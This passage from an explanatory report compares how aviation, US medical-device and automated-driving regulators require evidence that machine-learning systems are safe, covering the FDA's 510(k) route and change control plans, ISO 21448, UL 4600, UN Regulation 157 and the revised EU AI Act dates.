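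Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. The agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

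This objection is sensible because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But aviation came to rely on process because nobody can measure very low failure rates in a finished product, whether it is a network or ordinary software. Measuring the model may be enough for a cruising-altitude adviser, but it cannot be enough for a Level A system, for which neither agency yet has an agreed method. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, examined runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk and still recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

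### What the FDA requires

The FDA asks for more evidence as the risk of a device rises. Most AI devices pose moderate risk and go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For software that looks for pneumonia, the manufacturer usually runs it on stored X-rays with known diagnoses and compares the results with those of the earlier product. A moderate-risk device with no suitable predecessor can use the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials.

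Comparing each device with an earlier one can allow small losses in accuracy to accumulate. If each device can be two percentage points less accurate than its predecessor and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor could be ten points less accurate than the original. This may rarely happen, because manufacturers have commercial reasons to improve their products.

Few AI devices have had prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time instead of using existing records. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University examined 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies. In 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices. Public summaries described clinical performance studies for 505, of which 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised. Even if these two groups do not overlap, they make up less than 6% of the 903 devices. Some manufacturers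 may have done studies that the summaries leave out.

Stored scans can show whether software recognises a disease, but finding out whether patients benefit takes a trial such as LungIMPACT.

A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise clinicians from FDA device regulation, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. Epic's sepsis model went into use without FDA clearance. The FDA later indicated that it considers such software a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised another company's AI sepsis test.

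### Updating a medical model without a new review

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which discourages developers from improving a model. Since a law passed in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. A plan has three parts:

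- a description of each planned change, such as retraining the model on images from new scanners
- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Suppose a plan requires a retrained X-ray model to detect more than 90% of pneumonia cases, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval also above 90%. If a new version detects 285 of 300 cases, its rate is 95% and the interval starts at about 92%, so the manufacturer can release it. If it detects 275, or 92%, the interval starts below 90% and the old version stays in use.

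The protocol also has to control how often developers attempt the test. A version with a true detection rate of exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If developers test 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test images creates a related problem, because developers gradually tune the model to them.

A change plan partly addresses Koopman's objection that every update puts earlier evidence in question. It works because the change is narrow enough to test with a few hundred labelled cases. A test of similar size could not show that a self-driving car meets a requirement to have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

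### Monitoring medical devices in use

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can also order a study of a device already on sale. Branden Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

This system is much better at finding visible failures than wrong answers. A patient knows when an insulin pump stops working, but if a network misses a tumour, the doctor may discover it two years later and have no reason to connect it with the software. A gradual fall in accuracy after a hospital buys a new scanner might produce no reports at all. To detect it, somebody has to keep comparing the model's answers with later diagnoses, and the FDA does not generally require this. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance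 of AI devices in real use.

### Standards for automated driving

Carmakers use several standards together. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, as when a camera works normally but the neural network does not recognise a child in a costume. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. Developers use analysis and testing to find unknown hazards, then change the design or restrict the system's use to make the known ones safe.

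The division is useful, but nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain. If a long test finds no new ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often undiscovered hazards arise under the test conditions, but not on how much harm they can do.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components, including their data, training and monitoring. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes it as an emerging specification for AI assurance in cars. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but does not set a passing score or a minimum number of test miles. It also calls for companies to choose indicators that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in service. For example, a company that assumes its car detects 99.9% of pedestrians by a certain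 distance can check this against recordings every week.

### The UN regulations

UN vehicle regulations work through type approval. A manufacturer submits a vehicle design to a national authority, which has experts examine the evidence and test the vehicle before it goes on sale. The first regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157 from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It includes an unusually exact requirement for a slower car that cuts in ahead. If the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the gap is greater than:

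v²/12 + 0.35v

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the gap is in metres. The formula assumes that the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, it must avoid a collision whenever the other car cuts in more than 11.8 metres ahead. Engineers could prove that a braking monitor meets this requirement, much as they have for the safe following distance, but the proof would depend on detecting the other car in time.

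Most driving has no such formula. A UN working party approved the text of a much broader regulation in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The text requires the manufacturer to have a safety case for the vehicle and a safety management system that passes an audit. The authority checks the safety case with track and road tests. After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles and report safety problems.

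The text compares the automated system with a competent and careful human driver. This standard is more demanding than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted, but harder to measure. In the Santa Monica collision, the result depended on how fast a careful driver would have approached.

### US federal rules

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not test or approve a car's ability to drive itself before it goes on the road. A company that wants to sell vehicles without a steering wheel or other required equipment can apply for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

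Federal oversight therefore happens mostly after deployment. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it can investigate defects and require recalls. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and had a much lower injury rate than human drivers. Even so, the cars had broken a simple rule that a safety case could have listed as a separate claim.

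The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for an automated driving system.

### Where each system looks for evidence

| | Who does the testing | What the developer must show beforehand | What comes from service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The developer, with regulators reviewing the work | That the process and the product meet objectives that depend on the severity of a failure | Reports of faults and incidents, and measured performance under EASA's proposal |
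| US medical devices | The manufacturer, usually with stored patient data | Equivalence to an existing device or, for the riskiest, safety and effectiveness | Injuries, malfunctions and recalls, but few missed diagnoses |
| Road vehicles, UN text of 2026 | The manufacturer, with checks by the authority | An audited management system and a safety case | Safety problems that the manufacturer must report |
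| Road vehicles, US federal rules | The manufacturer | That the vehicle's equipment meets federal standards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

Independent groups such as Euro NCAP also test and rate cars, but a poor rating does not by itself keep a car off the market.

Aviation regulators require the most evidence in advance because an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people and failures at the acceptable rate are too rare to observe. But this caution may keep a learned system that would prevent accidents out of use for years, until there is an agreed method for approving it.

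The American approach to cars produces real-world evidence much faster, as Waymo's 271 million miles show. But other road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates, and regulators can compare companies only if the companies publish their mileage as well as their crashes.

Of the three fields, medicine has the weakest combination of evidence and error detection, because most devices enter use on the basis of stored data and their wrong answers are then hard to see. But it also has the easiest remedy, because hospitals can run randomised trials such as MASAI and LungIMPACT, whereas an airline cannot randomly assign passengers to an unproven landing system.

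### Dates under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them:

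| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients or safety components in managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

For aircraft and cars, the Act tells EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules for each sector, rather than applying those requirements directly. For aviation, this is the purpose of NPA 2025-07. The August 2028 date is therefore not a deadline for certifying a runway detector. Its developer has to wait for EASA's final rules or agree on special conditions with the agency in the meantime.
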